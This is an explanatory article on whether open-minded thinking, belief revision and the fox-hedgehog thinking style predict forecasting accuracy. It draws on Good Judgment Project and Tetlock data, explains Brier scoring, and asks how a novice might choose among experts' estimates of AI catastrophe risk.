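# Do open-minded thinking and belief updating predict forecasting accuracy, and can they show whom to trust on AI catastrophe?

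## How are forecasters scored, and which habits are said to mark the good ones?

Forecasting researchers study how accurately people put probabilities on future events, and which traits and habits go with accuracy. Psychologists in this field have run large contests, scored the entrants against what later happened, and compared the best with the rest. Some of them have suggested, based on the results, that someone who has no scores to go by could look at how a forecaster thinks and revises predictions. The risk that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe is an obvious case to try this on, because many people now want a view on it and few can follow the technical dispute.

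Informed people disagree widely about that risk. Evan Hubinger, who works at the AI company Anthropic on keeping AI systems in line with human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of the field, called 10% not unreasonable but added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who considers extinction the most likely outcome, and Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who objects that it must be possible to disprove a scientific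 claim.

Surveys do little to narrow the range. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that collects expert opinion on AI, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The 1,321 answers to one version of its question, about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The gap suggests that a minority gave very high estimates. Answers to another version had a median of 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports a December 2024 survey in which a quarter of researchers answered 1% or less and another quarter answered 25% or more. A Swedish newspaper polled 50 researchers and experts, and Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarizes the results. Three mathematics professors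 put the risk by 2050 at 60 to 80%, others called it low, and some said nobody knows enough to give a number.

Part of this spread comes from differences in the questions, since extinction within ten years and permanent loss of control by 2050 are different events. Forecasts also depend on the assumed pace of AI progress. Experts surveyed in May and June 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe before 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Their median was 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. But experts also disagree when they answer identical questions. On the same institute's expert panel, disagreement between experts makes up roughly half of the total variation in AI forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty makes up the other half, according to Murphy,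 Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

A novice, meaning someone who must choose whom to believe but cannot judge the technical arguments, has no easy way to make that choice about AI catastrophe. Nobody has a track record on it, in the sense of scored results on questions whose answers are known. Waiting for the answers will not help, because some of the questions run to 2100 and an extinction would leave nobody to score the forecasts.

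Forecasting researchers have proposed more measurable criteria for choosing between experts than philosophers have. A marker is an observable feature of a forecaster, other than past accuracy, that serves as evidence of accuracy. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) argue that markers would be most useful where past scores are missing, as with a newly hired analyst or a question that resolves only in the distant future, such as the effects of a disruptive technology. To test a marker, researchers first need forecasters whose accuracy they can measure.

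### The tournament of 2011 to 2015

Most of the data come from one forecasting tournament, in which many people gave probabilities for the same questions and were scored once the answers were known. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence community, sponsored it from 2011 to 2015. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, six teams competed, each using its own method to produce probabilities for hundreds of geopolitical questions. The Good Judgment Project (GJP), led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. A typical question was whether Angela Merkel would win the next election for chancellor of Germany (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017, *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*).

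GJP found its volunteers through mailing lists, blogs, personal contacts and press coverage. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree, or to be close to finishing one, and took a battery of psychological tests before each season. GJP's measures of intelligence and open-mindedness come from these tests. Each of the four seasons lasted nine to ten months and had more than 100 questions. Volunteers chose which questions to answer and could change their probabilities until the question closed. GJP decided at random who received training in probability and who worked in teams or alone. About half took the training, which lasted roughly an hour.

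Anyone who answered at least 25 questions in a season received a gift certificate, worth $150 at first and $250 later. The payment did not depend on accuracy, but a leaderboard listed the fifty best forecasters in each condition. The top 2% at the end of a season became "superforecasters" and could join small teams of other superforecasters for the next season.

Because of this design, any marker from GJP can only distinguish better from worse forecasters among educated volunteers answering short-term questions with clear answers. Half of the 481 questions that Atanasov and colleagues analyzed closed within 81 days.

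### The Brier score

GJP measured accuracy with the Brier score. For a yes/no question, let f be the probability that the forecaster put on the answer that turned out to be true. The score is then

Brier score = 2(1 − f)²

so that 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. A forecaster who puts 80% on "yes" has f = 0.8 if the answer is yes and f = 0.2 if it is no.

| Probability on the favored answer | Score if that answer is right | Score if it is wrong |
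|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.08 | 1.28 |
| 95% | 0.005 | 1.805 |

Going from 80% to 95% improves the score by 0.075 when the forecaster is right and worsens it by 0.525 when she is wrong, so the bolder number helps on average only if she is right more than seven times in eight. More generally, a forecaster gets the best average score by stating what she really believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. If she believes 80% and says so, her expected score is 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 1.28 = 0.32. If she says 95% to sound decisive, it worsens to 0.365, and if she retreats to 50%, it worsens to 0.50. Witkowski and colleagues use a version of the score that runs from 0 to 1 and in which high scores are good, so readers comparing papers have to check the direction.

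One rare event also gives little evidence about which forecaster is better. Suppose one expert gives a catastrophe a 2% chance and another gives it 10%, and it does not happen. Their scores are 0.0008 and 0.02. The second expert does slightly worse, and the gap would be the same even if 10% had been the correct probability.

Forecasters could change their minds while a question was open, sometimes for months, so GJP scored each person's latest forecast every day and averaged the daily scores. If a question is open for ten days and ends in "yes", someone who says 50% for five days and 80% for the other five gets (5 × 0.50 + 5 × 0.08) ÷ 10 = 0.29. For questions a person skipped, and for the days before their first forecast, GJP filled in the average score of the others in the same condition. This gave volunteers a reason to answer where they expected to beat the average. Atanasov and colleagues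 leave these filled-in scores out of their analysis. Where the possible answers had a natural order, from low to high, GJP used a variant that gives better scores for probability placed close to the correct category.

Raw scores are misleading when people answer different questions, because some questions are much harder than others. The usual remedy is the standardized Brier score, which is calculated by subtracting the mean score of all forecasters on a question from the forecaster's own score, then dividing by the standard deviation (the typical spread around the mean). On an easy question with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05, a score of 0.05 becomes −1. On a hard question with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.20, a score of 0.40 also becomes −1. The raw scores differ by a factor of eight, but both are one standard deviation better than the mean. Standardized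 scores only measure performance relative to other forecasters, so a good score in a weak crowd may still be a poor forecast.

*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes other variants of the Brier score. The delta Brier score compares a forecast with the crowd's consensus at the same moment, so that late forecasters don't look skilled just because the answer had become obvious. The normalized Brier score transforms the scores so that their distribution is closer to a bell curve, for use in statistical models that assume a bell curve.

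### Calibration and discrimination

A single score mixes two abilities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred events and about seventy happen, she is well calibrated at that level. If only fifty happen, she is overconfident. Discrimination is how well a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Someone who says 50% about everything has no discrimination, even if half of the events happen and her calibration is perfect.

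The Brier score breaks down into these parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen, so it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions. If 50 of 100 questions resolve "yes", the uncertainty is 0.50. A forecaster who always says 50% has no calibration error and no discrimination, and scores 0.50. Another says 80% on fifty questions, 40 of which resolve "yes", and 20% on the other fifty, 10 of which resolve "yes". She has no calibration error and a discrimination of 0.18, so she scores 0.32. A timid forecaster might say 60% before every event that happens and 40% before every event that doesn't. His discrimination is perfect, at 0.50, but his calibration error is 0.32, so he also scores 0.32. He would be a more useful adviser than she is once someone noticed that the events he puts at 60% always happen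 and those he puts at 40% never do.

AI Impacts gives a calibration figure of 0.01 for superforecasters and interprets it as an average gap of one percentage point between stated probability and actual frequency. This may understate the gap, because the figure could be the calibration term of the Brier score, which squares the gaps. In that case, the typical gap would be about seven to ten points. Calibration can only be measured over many forecasts, so an observer cannot check whether a single forecast, such as a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction, is well calibrated.

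### The habits

AI Impacts listed the factors associated with good forecasting in the GJP data, ranked roughly by importance and confidence together. Past performance in the same broad domain comes first, followed by making more predictions on the same question and by time spent deliberating. "Active open-mindedness" is ninth of fifteen, below intelligence and domain expertise. The list also includes practices such as starting from similar past cases. AI Impacts warns about applying the list to AI, because the questions were mainly about geopolitical events a few years away at most, and the findings may not carry over to technological change or longer horizons.

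Most claims about good forecasters' habits of thought concern three kinds of marker. The first is actively open-minded thinking (AOT), the disposition to look for evidence against one's own view and weigh it fairly, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. The second is how often a forecaster changes a probability and by how much. The third is style of reasoning, which includes features of forecasters' written reasons and Tetlock's contrast between "foxes", who draw on many ideas and qualify their claims, and "hedgehogs", who explain most things by one big idea.

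### What a correlation means for a choice between two people

Researchers usually report the link between a marker and accuracy as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no linear relation. Many published correlations are negative only because lower Brier scores are better. Atanasov and Himmelstein list a correlation of −0.10 for AOT in one GJP analysis, so more open-minded people tended to make slightly smaller errors. They list +0.45 for the size of a person's revisions, so people who revised their forecasts in larger steps tended to make larger errors.

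An r of 0.10 or 0.45 is hard to picture. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, offers a conversion that suits the novice's problem. Draw two forecasters at random and bet on the one who looks better on the marker. The bet succeeds if the difference between them on the marker and the difference in accuracy point the same way. When marker and accuracy together follow a normal distribution, those two differences are normal as well, with the same correlation r. The chance that they point the same way is

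1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. Wuensch (2015), in *CL*, illustrates it with the heights of fathers and sons, which correlate at 0.40: if Joe is taller than Sam, the chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's son is 63%.

The table applies the formula to figures from forecasting research, without their signs.

| r | Where a figure of this size occurs | Chance of picking the more accurate of two people |
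|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | AOT questionnaire, GJP volunteers | 53% |
| 0.20 | Median of published correlations for measures that do not use past accuracy (Atanasov and Himmelstein) | 56% |
| 0.32 | Frequency of revision, 515 GJP forecasters (Atanasov and colleagues) | 60% |
| 0.45 | Size of revisions, the same 515 forecasters, tested on a separate set of questions | 65% |
| 0.75 | Accuracy on other questions, the same 515 forecasters | 77% |

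A coin toss would be right 50% of the time, so a marker at r = 0.20 gets about six more choices in a hundred right. Some of these percentages are less exact than they look, because real markers are not always normally distributed. Frequency of revision, for example, is heavily skewed, since most people in the sample of 515 revised little and a few revised a great deal.

The percentages are also averages over all possible pairs, including pairs who hardly differ on the marker. A novice who compares two very different people can do better. If one forecaster is one standard deviation above the mean on a marker and the other is one standard deviation below, the same normal model gives 61% for r = 0.20, compared with 56% in the table, and 76% for r = 0.45, compared with 65%.

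Luck in the scores also weakens every correlation with accuracy. To measure how much luck remains, Witkowski and colleagues took 210 pairs of GJP forecasters who had answered at least 60 questions in common and scored each pair on two random sets of 30 questions. The same person won both sets 71% of the time. If c is the chance that one set picks out the truly better forecaster, two sets will agree with probability c² + (1 − c)², and an agreement of 0.71 gives c = 0.82. A novice who trusted whichever forecaster scored better on 30 questions would therefore choose the weaker one about 18% of the time.

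## Did foxes forecast better than hedgehogs?

Philip Tetlock compared foxes and hedgehogs before the Good Judgment Project began. He started collecting predictions from political experts in the 1980s and published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He took the labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who had found them in a line by the Greek poet Archilochus about a fox that knows many things and a hedgehog that knows one big thing.

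According to Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends. He asked them for probabilities on questions inside and outside their own fields, and asked how they had reached their forecasts and dealt with failures. The experts came from politics, academia, business and journalism, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. By 2003 Tetlock had 82,361 forecasts. A Long Now Foundation (2007) summary of one of his talks gives 28,000 for the same 284 experts. The two totals may only reflect different ways of counting, since many questions had three possible outcomes and each outcome needed its own probability.

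The three outcomes were that something would get better, stay the same or get worse. Someone who knows nothing can give each a third. With three outcomes, the Brier score is the sum of the three squared errors, so this guesser always gets 0.67. An expert who puts 80% on one outcome and 10% on each of the others gets 0.06 if she is right and 1.46 if she is wrong. She beats the guesser only if her favored outcome happens more than 57% of the time. If it happens half the time, she knows something about the subject, since chance would be a third, but she still scores worse than the guesser because 80% was too confident.

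Tschoegl and Armstrong report that Tetlock's experts barely outperformed informed non-experts, if at all, and often did worse than they would have by assigning equal probabilities to every outcome. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock describes serious overconfidence as the book's major finding.

### The style questionnaire

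Tetlock then looked for traits that distinguished the better forecasters. According to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, education, years of experience, academic employment, access to classified information and left or right politics made no significant difference, although moderates generally did somewhat better than extremists. Style of thinking correlated most strongly with accuracy.

Tetlock measured thinking style with a questionnaire of 13 statements, which Overcoming Bias' *Quiz* reproduces from the book's appendix. Agreeing with "I usually make important decisions quickly and confidently" counts toward the hedgehog end, while agreeing with "I prefer interacting with people whose opinions are very different from my own" counts toward the fox end. Tetlock weighted the statements by factor analysis, a technique for finding a common dimension behind answers that tend to go together.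 The quiz rescales his weights to whole points, so that scores run from −54 (hedgehog) to +54 (fox), and these two statements are worth 4 points each. For the heaviest item, worth 7 points, respondents read a description of Berlin's two types and say where they would place themselves.

The questionnaire mixes personal habits with opinions about politics. One item, for example, is about whether politics is more like an unpredictable cloud or a predictable clock. People who consider politics unpredictable will probably give cautious probabilities, which improves scores in an overconfident group. Part of the link between thinking style and accuracy could therefore come from what foxes believe about politics rather than how they think.

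### The results

Overcoming Bias compares the groups with mechanical methods on an accuracy scale where higher is better. The units have no everyday meaning, so only the order and the relative distances between scores matter.

| Source of the forecasts | Score |
|---|---|
| Frequencies in the recent past, "expansive" version | −0.045 |
| Frequencies in the recent past, "restrictive" version | −0.025 |
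| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Random guessing | −0.01 |
| All experts | 0.00 |
| Frequencies over the whole period, including the years to be forecast | 0.00 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Extrapolation of each case's recent past, aggressive version | 0.025 |
| Extrapolation of each case's recent past, cautious version | 0.035 |
| Statistical models fitted to past data | 0.07 |

Foxes forecast better than hedgehogs, who did worse than random guessing. But extrapolating the recent past beat the average fox, and statistical models did far better than either group. The models explained 47% of the variation in outcomes on average, compared with about 20% for the best human forecasters and less than 7% for the worst hedgehogs. Foxes did beat the rules that used only past frequencies, so Tschoegl and Armstrong slightly overstate the case when they write that neither group beat simple rules.

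In *Expert Political Judgment*, foxes did better than hedgehogs on both calibration and discrimination, according to Collins. Atanasov and Himmelstein give the correlation between the style score and calibration as 0.35 in their table and 0.30 in their text. By the conversion in the previous section, a novice who picks the more fox-like of two random experts would get the better calibrated one 60 or 61% of the time. For a clear fox and a clear hedgehog, one standard deviation on either side of the mean, that rises to between 67 and 70%.

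Foxes forecast better inside their fields of expertise than outside them, while hedgehogs forecast worse. Hedgehogs with extreme political views also did far worse than moderate hedgehogs, but extremism made little difference among foxes. Hedgehogs may do worse in their own fields because a specialist with one big idea can always find more facts that fit it, and so becomes more confident without becoming more accurate.

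Tetlock has written, in a passage quoted by AI Impacts, that the experts' accuracy fell toward chance five years out. Still, those who did well on short-term questions tended to do well on long-term ones. Atanasov and Himmelstein list a correlation of 0.53 between calibration on the two kinds of question, and one of 0.39 between calibration inside and outside an expert's specialty. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy fell faster with the length of the forecast on topics where experts had shown no advantage in shorter-range forecasts.

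More famous experts tended to be more overconfident. Tetlock asked the experts how often they advised policymakers, consulted for government or business, and gave interviews. This measure of fame correlated with overconfidence at 0.33, and a count of media mentions correlated at 0.26. At 0.33, the more famous of two random experts is the more overconfident one about 61% of the time. According to Tschoegl and Armstrong, Tetlock's explanation is that a single-minded, combative hedgehog makes better television than a fox who qualifies everything. If he is right, novices who find experts through the media are choosing from a group with too many hedgehogs.

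### Did the experts change their minds?

Foxes are supposed to be more willing to give up a view, and Tetlock tested this. Before the outcome was known, he asked the experts how confident they were in their own view of the situation, and how likely various outcomes were if that view was right and if a rival view was right. These answers imply how much each outcome should change their confidence. After the outcome was known, he asked again how confident they were and compared the actual change with the implied one.

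Suppose an expert is 80% confident that her view of a regime is right. She gives a reform a 90% chance if she is right and a 30% chance if her rivals are. The reform doesn't happen. The chance of this was 10% on her view and 70% on the rival view, so her confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.36

or 36%, a drop of 44 points. According to Collins, foxes who were surprised by a result moved about 59% of the prescribed amount, and hedgehogs moved 19%. In this example, the typical fox would end at about 54% and the typical hedgehog at about 72%. In some of the exercises, hedgehogs even moved in the wrong direction and became more confident after a failed prediction.

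The test measures whether experts change their minds as they earlier said they would, so it doesn't depend on Tetlock's opinion of what the evidence showed. It doesn't measure accuracy, because an expert could update perfectly from badly chosen starting numbers and still forecast badly. Foxes also showed less hindsight bias, the tendency to remember a forecast as closer to the outcome than it was.

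Experts who didn't update their beliefs after a failed prediction usually gave a reason. CXO Advisory lists three that Tetlock catalogued: the prediction was only off on timing, it was a close call, or the expert had bad luck. Others argued that the forecast's conditions had never been met. Any of these can be true, but an honest expert would also have to apply them to successes and admit that some correct predictions were close calls. The timing defense is especially hard to refute when the prediction had no date.

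### Too many scenarios

One of Tetlock's experiments produced results unfavorable to foxes. Consultants who sell scenario exercises ask their clients to imagine a wide range of futures in detail, on the theory that this reduces overconfidence. Tetlock had his experts do the same for the possible breakup of Canada and for the Japanese economy. The economist Bryan Caplan describes the results in Bet On It's *Mind Wide Open*.

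Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100%, as they must when exactly one outcome will happen. Afterwards, the average total on the Canadian question was 158%. The experts had imagined Quebec leaving, then the Maritimes staying with Ontario while Alberta moved closer to the United States, and each scenario seemed more likely once they had imagined it in detail. They also raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen, which made their forecasts less accurate.

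The foxes who specialized in the topic were the most affected. Hedgehogs' scores hardly changed, because they tended to dismiss scenarios that didn't fit their theories. Dividing every probability by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100%, but it would correct the individual forecasts only if they had all grown in the same proportion. The probability of a vivid scenario probably grows more than that of a dull one.

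The psychology resembles an older finding that Dan Gardner and Tetlock mention in *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011). People often judge mass drowning caused by a dam collapse in California to be more likely than mass drowning in California from any cause. That can't be right, because the second event includes the first. Detail makes a story easier to believe, even though each added detail can only make it less probable.

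The experiment is evidence against assuming that the more open-minded a forecaster is, the more accurate she will be. Considering more possibilities helps a forecaster who has ignored them, but only if she also makes their probabilities add up to 100%. Considering more possibilities without doing this made the experts' forecasts less accurate.

### Objections

In *Tackling Tetlock*, on Bet On It, Caplan objects to Tetlock's choice of questions. Tetlock avoided questions that experts would have considered dumb, which in practice excluded matters on which they agree. The study therefore shows that experts are overconfident about controversial questions, but not that their settled knowledge is unreliable. I think Caplan is right, but his objection doesn't help much with AI catastrophe, a subject on which experts disagree.

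Others object to the division into two types. The questionnaire gives a score on a continuous scale, and many people score near the middle. Hal Finney, who wrote the Overcoming Bias posts, scored −7 and described himself as weakly hedgehog. Dividing people into two groups hides the differences within each group, but the correlation of 0.30 to 0.35 is calculated from the individual scores. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita argues that the best approach combines the two styles, with experts supplying the facts and a formal theory turning them into predictions. Gardner and Tetlock reply that he might be right, but that his method should first compete under a neutral referee. They add that beating most individual experts proves little, because a plain average of the same experts' forecasts often does that too.

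The questionnaire also relies on people's descriptions of themselves. Finney found it difficult to answer without bias because he already knew that foxes did better. This matters more for anyone who takes the test now than for Tetlock's original experts, who answered before the book made foxes look good.

The economist John Cochrane defends hedgehogs on different grounds. He argues that they are good at conditional forecasts, such as what will follow if a government adopts a certain policy, and that Tetlock mostly asked for unconditional ones. Gardner and Tetlock agree that someone should test this, but they doubt that Cochrane is right. They know of almost no evidence that experts predict policy changes any better or worse than they predict the consequences. They also point out that experts become less accurate as they judge more complex combinations of events. Conditional forecasts are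 also hard to score, because a forecaster can always say that the government didn't adopt quite the policy she had in mind.

Gardner and Tetlock find another defense more plausible, that hedgehogs are bold and account for a disproportionate share of the spectacular hits. But they also raise many false alarms, and whether the hits justify those is a value judgment. Suppose a crisis hits one country in ten. A forecaster who gives every country 10% gets an average Brier score of 0.18, where lower is better, while one who gives every country 60% gets 0.68. The bold forecaster can claim to have predicted every crisis, but he matches the other's score only if the user weights errors about crises roughly five times as heavily as errors about quiet countries. A user who fears crises that much can take precautions at 10% and doesn't need an inflated forecast.

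Tschoegl and Armstrong suggest a better use for hedgehogs. Tschoegl worked as an economic forecaster in Tokyo, and his clients consulted several forecasters to learn the range of possible outcomes as well as the most likely one. His rule of thumb for doing this is to talk to four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic hedgehog, then take the average and the spread. This works because the errors of opposed hedgehogs largely cancel out. In Tetlock's data, the hedgehogs' mean forecast differed little from the foxes'. Listening to hedgehogs therefore does less harm to a novice who can consult several people than to one who has to pick a single adviser.

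### The scale in the Good Judgment Project

Tetlock found the fox-hedgehog difference by searching through many possible traits, and the strongest result of such a search often looks weaker in new data. GJP provided new data. Its volunteers answered a single question asking whether they were foxes or hedgehogs, as well as a ten-item version of the scale.

The link between hedgehog scores and accuracy nearly disappeared in later work. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite an earlier GJP analysis that found a correlation of 0.09 between hedgehog scores and standardized Brier scores. In their own analysis of 311 forecasters, the correlation using the ten-item scale was 0.08. Neither result was statistically significant. Hedgehogs were still slightly less accurate, as Tetlock would expect, but choosing the foxier of two forecasters would identify the more accurate one only about 53% of the time.

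The correlation is weak partly because the scale is unreliable. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a questionnaire's items point the same way, was only 0.31 for the ten items, out of a maximum of 1. Such a noisy measure weakens any correlation. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the reliability, which gives 0.08 ÷ √0.31, or about 0.14, and would raise the novice's chance to about 55%. With 311 people, however, the uncorrected correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.03 and 0.19, and correcting 0.19 gives 0.34. The GJP data therefore can't rule out that a better measure of style would predict accuracy as well as style did in Tetlock's book, but they do show that this questionnaire is nearly useless for choosing between volunteers in a tournament.

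The two studies also differ in ways that could shrink a real effect in GJP's data. Tetlock's correlation is with calibration, and most GJP forecasters were fairly well calibrated, so the best of them stood out mainly by their discrimination. GJP's questions usually closed within months, and a forecaster who relies on a grand theory has less room to go wrong on those than on questions about the next five or ten years. GJP's volunteers could also see how they were doing on a leaderboard, while Tetlock's experts had careers, and sometimes audiences, that depended on defending a point of view.

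## Do people who score high on open-minded thinking forecast better?

GJP's volunteers also answered a questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking (AOT), the habit of looking for evidence against one's own view. According to the psychologist Jonathan Baron, who introduced the concept in the 1980s, good thinkers weigh new evidence that contradicts a belief they favor, spend enough time on a problem before giving up, and consider other people's opinions carefully when forming their own.

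Forecasting researchers usually measure AOT with a short scale, such as the seven statements in Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013), *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*. Respondents rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7. Agreeing that "People should take into consideration evidence that goes against their beliefs" raises the score, while agreeing that "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness" or that "Intuition is the best guide in making decisions" lowers it. Four of the seven statements are reverse-scored like this, so someone who agrees with everything scores near the middle.

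### Three experiments on gathering information

Haran and colleagues studied whether AOT predicts accuracy and, if so, how. They compared it with three other traits that might make people work harder at an estimate: need for cognition (enjoying effortful thought), grit (persevering toward long-term goals) and maximizing (searching for the best option instead of settling for a good enough one). They recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and gave each of them 50 cents.

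In the first study, 183 people looked for four seconds at a screen of scattered objects, such as 47 balls in four colors, and could look again as often as they liked. They then named the most common type of object and gave a range that they were 80% sure contained the total number. Each person did four tasks, looking 5.7 times on average. They picked the right type 72% of the time, but their ranges contained the true total only 52% of the time, so they were overconfident about the ranges.

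Of the four traits, only AOT predicted performance. Its correlation was about 0.18 with correct choices and 0.28 with accurate ranges.

Haran and colleagues used a mediation analysis to test whether open-minded people did better because they looked more often. This method splits a correlation into a part that runs through an intermediate step, here the number of looks, and a part that doesn't. First, AOT has to predict accuracy. It also has to predict the number of looks, which it did, at about 0.25. Next, the number of looks has to predict accuracy among people with the same AOT score. If it does, the link between AOT and accuracy should shrink once the researchers hold the number of looks constant.

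Calculated from the published figures, the link between looks and correct choices is about 0.40 among people with equal AOT scores. Looking therefore accounts for 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10 of AOT's total link of 0.18 with correct choices. The remaining 0.08 is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of 183. The same calculation for the ranges gives 0.06 out of 0.28. So looking more often explains over half of AOT's link with correct choices but less than a quarter of its link with accurate ranges. Open-minded people may also have had a better sense of how wrong they could be.

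These results are still correlations. A conscientious worker might endorse open-mindedness, take more looks and concentrate harder on each one. In the second study, Haran and colleagues therefore gave 220 new people the same tasks but randomly assigned them two, five or eight looks. People with two looks chose correctly 61% of the time, compared with 72% for five looks and 71% for eight, so more information helped up to a point. When people could not choose how many looks to take, neither AOT nor any other trait predicted performance.

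This fits the idea that open-minded people do better because they gather more information, but the test had limits. A study of 220 people would miss a true correlation of 0.10 about two times in three. Haran and colleagues also point out that participants had no opinion about the objects before seeing them. Without a favored belief to weigh evidence against, they could not benefit from one of the main habits in Baron's account. An expert judging a subject she has written about for years is likely to have a favored belief.

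In the third study, two hundred people picked the winners of ten real American football games from an earlier season, which the researchers didn't identify. Before each pick, they could request up to ten facts, such as a team's record or its injuries. On average, they requested 2.1 facts per game and got 5.65 games right. Always picking the team with the better record would have got six right.

People with higher AOT scores again gathered more information. In the six games that the team with the better record won, AOT correlated at about 0.21 with correct picks. In the four upsets, the correlation was −0.13, just short of statistical significance. It was negative because the facts favored the wrong team and open-minded people had read more of them. Separating the games this way makes AOT look more useful than it is, since nobody can know in advance which games will be upsets. Over all ten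 games, the gains and losses partly cancel out. Gathering more evidence helps when the evidence favors what will happen, which a forecaster can't always tell.

### The correlations in forecasting tournaments

The experiments involved simple estimates and a few games. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) tested whether AOT predicts accuracy in forecasting world events. They studied 743 GJP volunteers who took part in both of the first two seasons and made at least 30 predictions. The volunteers attempted an average of 121 of the 199 questions.

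AOT correlated with standardized Brier scores at −0.10. With 743 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.03 to −0.17. At −0.10, the novice has a 53% chance of picking the more accurate of two random volunteers by choosing the one with the higher AOT score. That chance rises to 56% if one volunteer scores one standard deviation above the mean and the other scores one below.

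Tests of intelligence and political knowledge predicted accuracy better than AOT did. Each correlated with standardized Brier scores at −0.22, which gives the novice a 57% chance. Mellers and colleagues list open-mindedness with these two among the key predictors of accuracy, but AOT alone accounts for about 1% of the variation in accuracy, while each of the other two accounts for about 5%. A scale of the need for closure (wanting a quick conclusion and disliking ambiguity) had no significant link with accuracy, and neither did the fox-hedgehog question.

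Intelligence also predicted accuracy less well over time. Scores on a pattern-completion test correlated with accuracy scores, where lower is better, at −0.22 on the first 50 questions to close and at −0.10 on the last 50. Mellers and colleagues had predicted that the correlation would weaken if practice makes up for differences in ability. Intelligence tests may therefore predict accuracy less well for experienced forecasters than for beginners.

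AOT predicted accuracy only weakly, partly because most of the volunteers scored high. Their average was 5.91 out of 7, and nobody scored below 4. The scale can't separate people well when almost everyone agrees with its statements, so AOT might predict accuracy better in a more varied group. But a novice comparing published experts probably faces an equally narrow range, since few experts would admit to ignoring evidence. The scale is also imprecise, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.65, but correcting for that only raises the correlation from 0.10 to 0.12.

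Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, repeated the comparison in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a later tournament by the same sponsor. The first season, in 2018, used volunteers, and the analysis covers the 326 who made at least five forecasts. The second, in 2019, used 547 paid workers from Mechanical Turk. They calculated each person's skill in three ways, which adjust differently for the difficulty and timing of forecasts, so the table gives a range for each of their correlations. Positive numbers mean higher scorers were more accurate, and a dash means there is no matching figure.

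| Measure | GJP, 743 volunteers | 2018 season, 326 volunteers | 2019 season, 547 paid workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOT | 0.10 | 0.15 to 0.20 | 0.00 to 0.04 |
| Need for cognition | – | 0.14 to 0.17 | – |
| Intelligence, several tests combined | 0.22 | 0.20 to 0.22 | – |
| Completing number series | – | 0.15 to 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 | 0.09 to 0.11 | 0.10 to 0.11 |

In 2018, actively open-minded thinking (AOT) predicted accuracy nearly as well as intelligence did. A novice who chose the higher AOT scorer of two forecasters would have had a 55 or 56% chance of picking the better one. Need for cognition predicted accuracy almost as well, although it had failed to predict performance in Haran and colleagues' experiments. The two traits overlap, and both may reflect a general willingness to make an effort.

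In 2019, the link between AOT and accuracy disappeared. Problems with the questionnaire may be part of the reason, because its alpha fell from 0.64 to 0.24. Some paid workers may have clicked through it without reading closely, which would especially harm the reliability of a scale with reversed items. If the 2018 answers had been equally noisy, a correlation of 0.18 would have shrunk to about 0.11. The 2019 correlations are lower still, though chance could explain the rest of the gap. A statistical model that combined all the measures gave AOT more weight than its simple correlations suggest, but it still accounted for only about 3% of the differences in forecasters' accuracy.

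Across these samples, intelligence tests predicted accuracy every time, while AOT did so for volunteers and failed for paid workers.

### Why the link disappears when other measures are added

Atanasov and colleagues, who studied how GJP forecasters revise their predictions, found no significant association between AOT and accuracy when other measures were held constant. Their regression covered the 382 forecasters with complete test results and controlled for fluid intelligence (reasoning on unfamiliar problems), political knowledge, training and three measures of how people revised their forecasts. The coefficient for AOT was −0.012, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.034 to 0.010.

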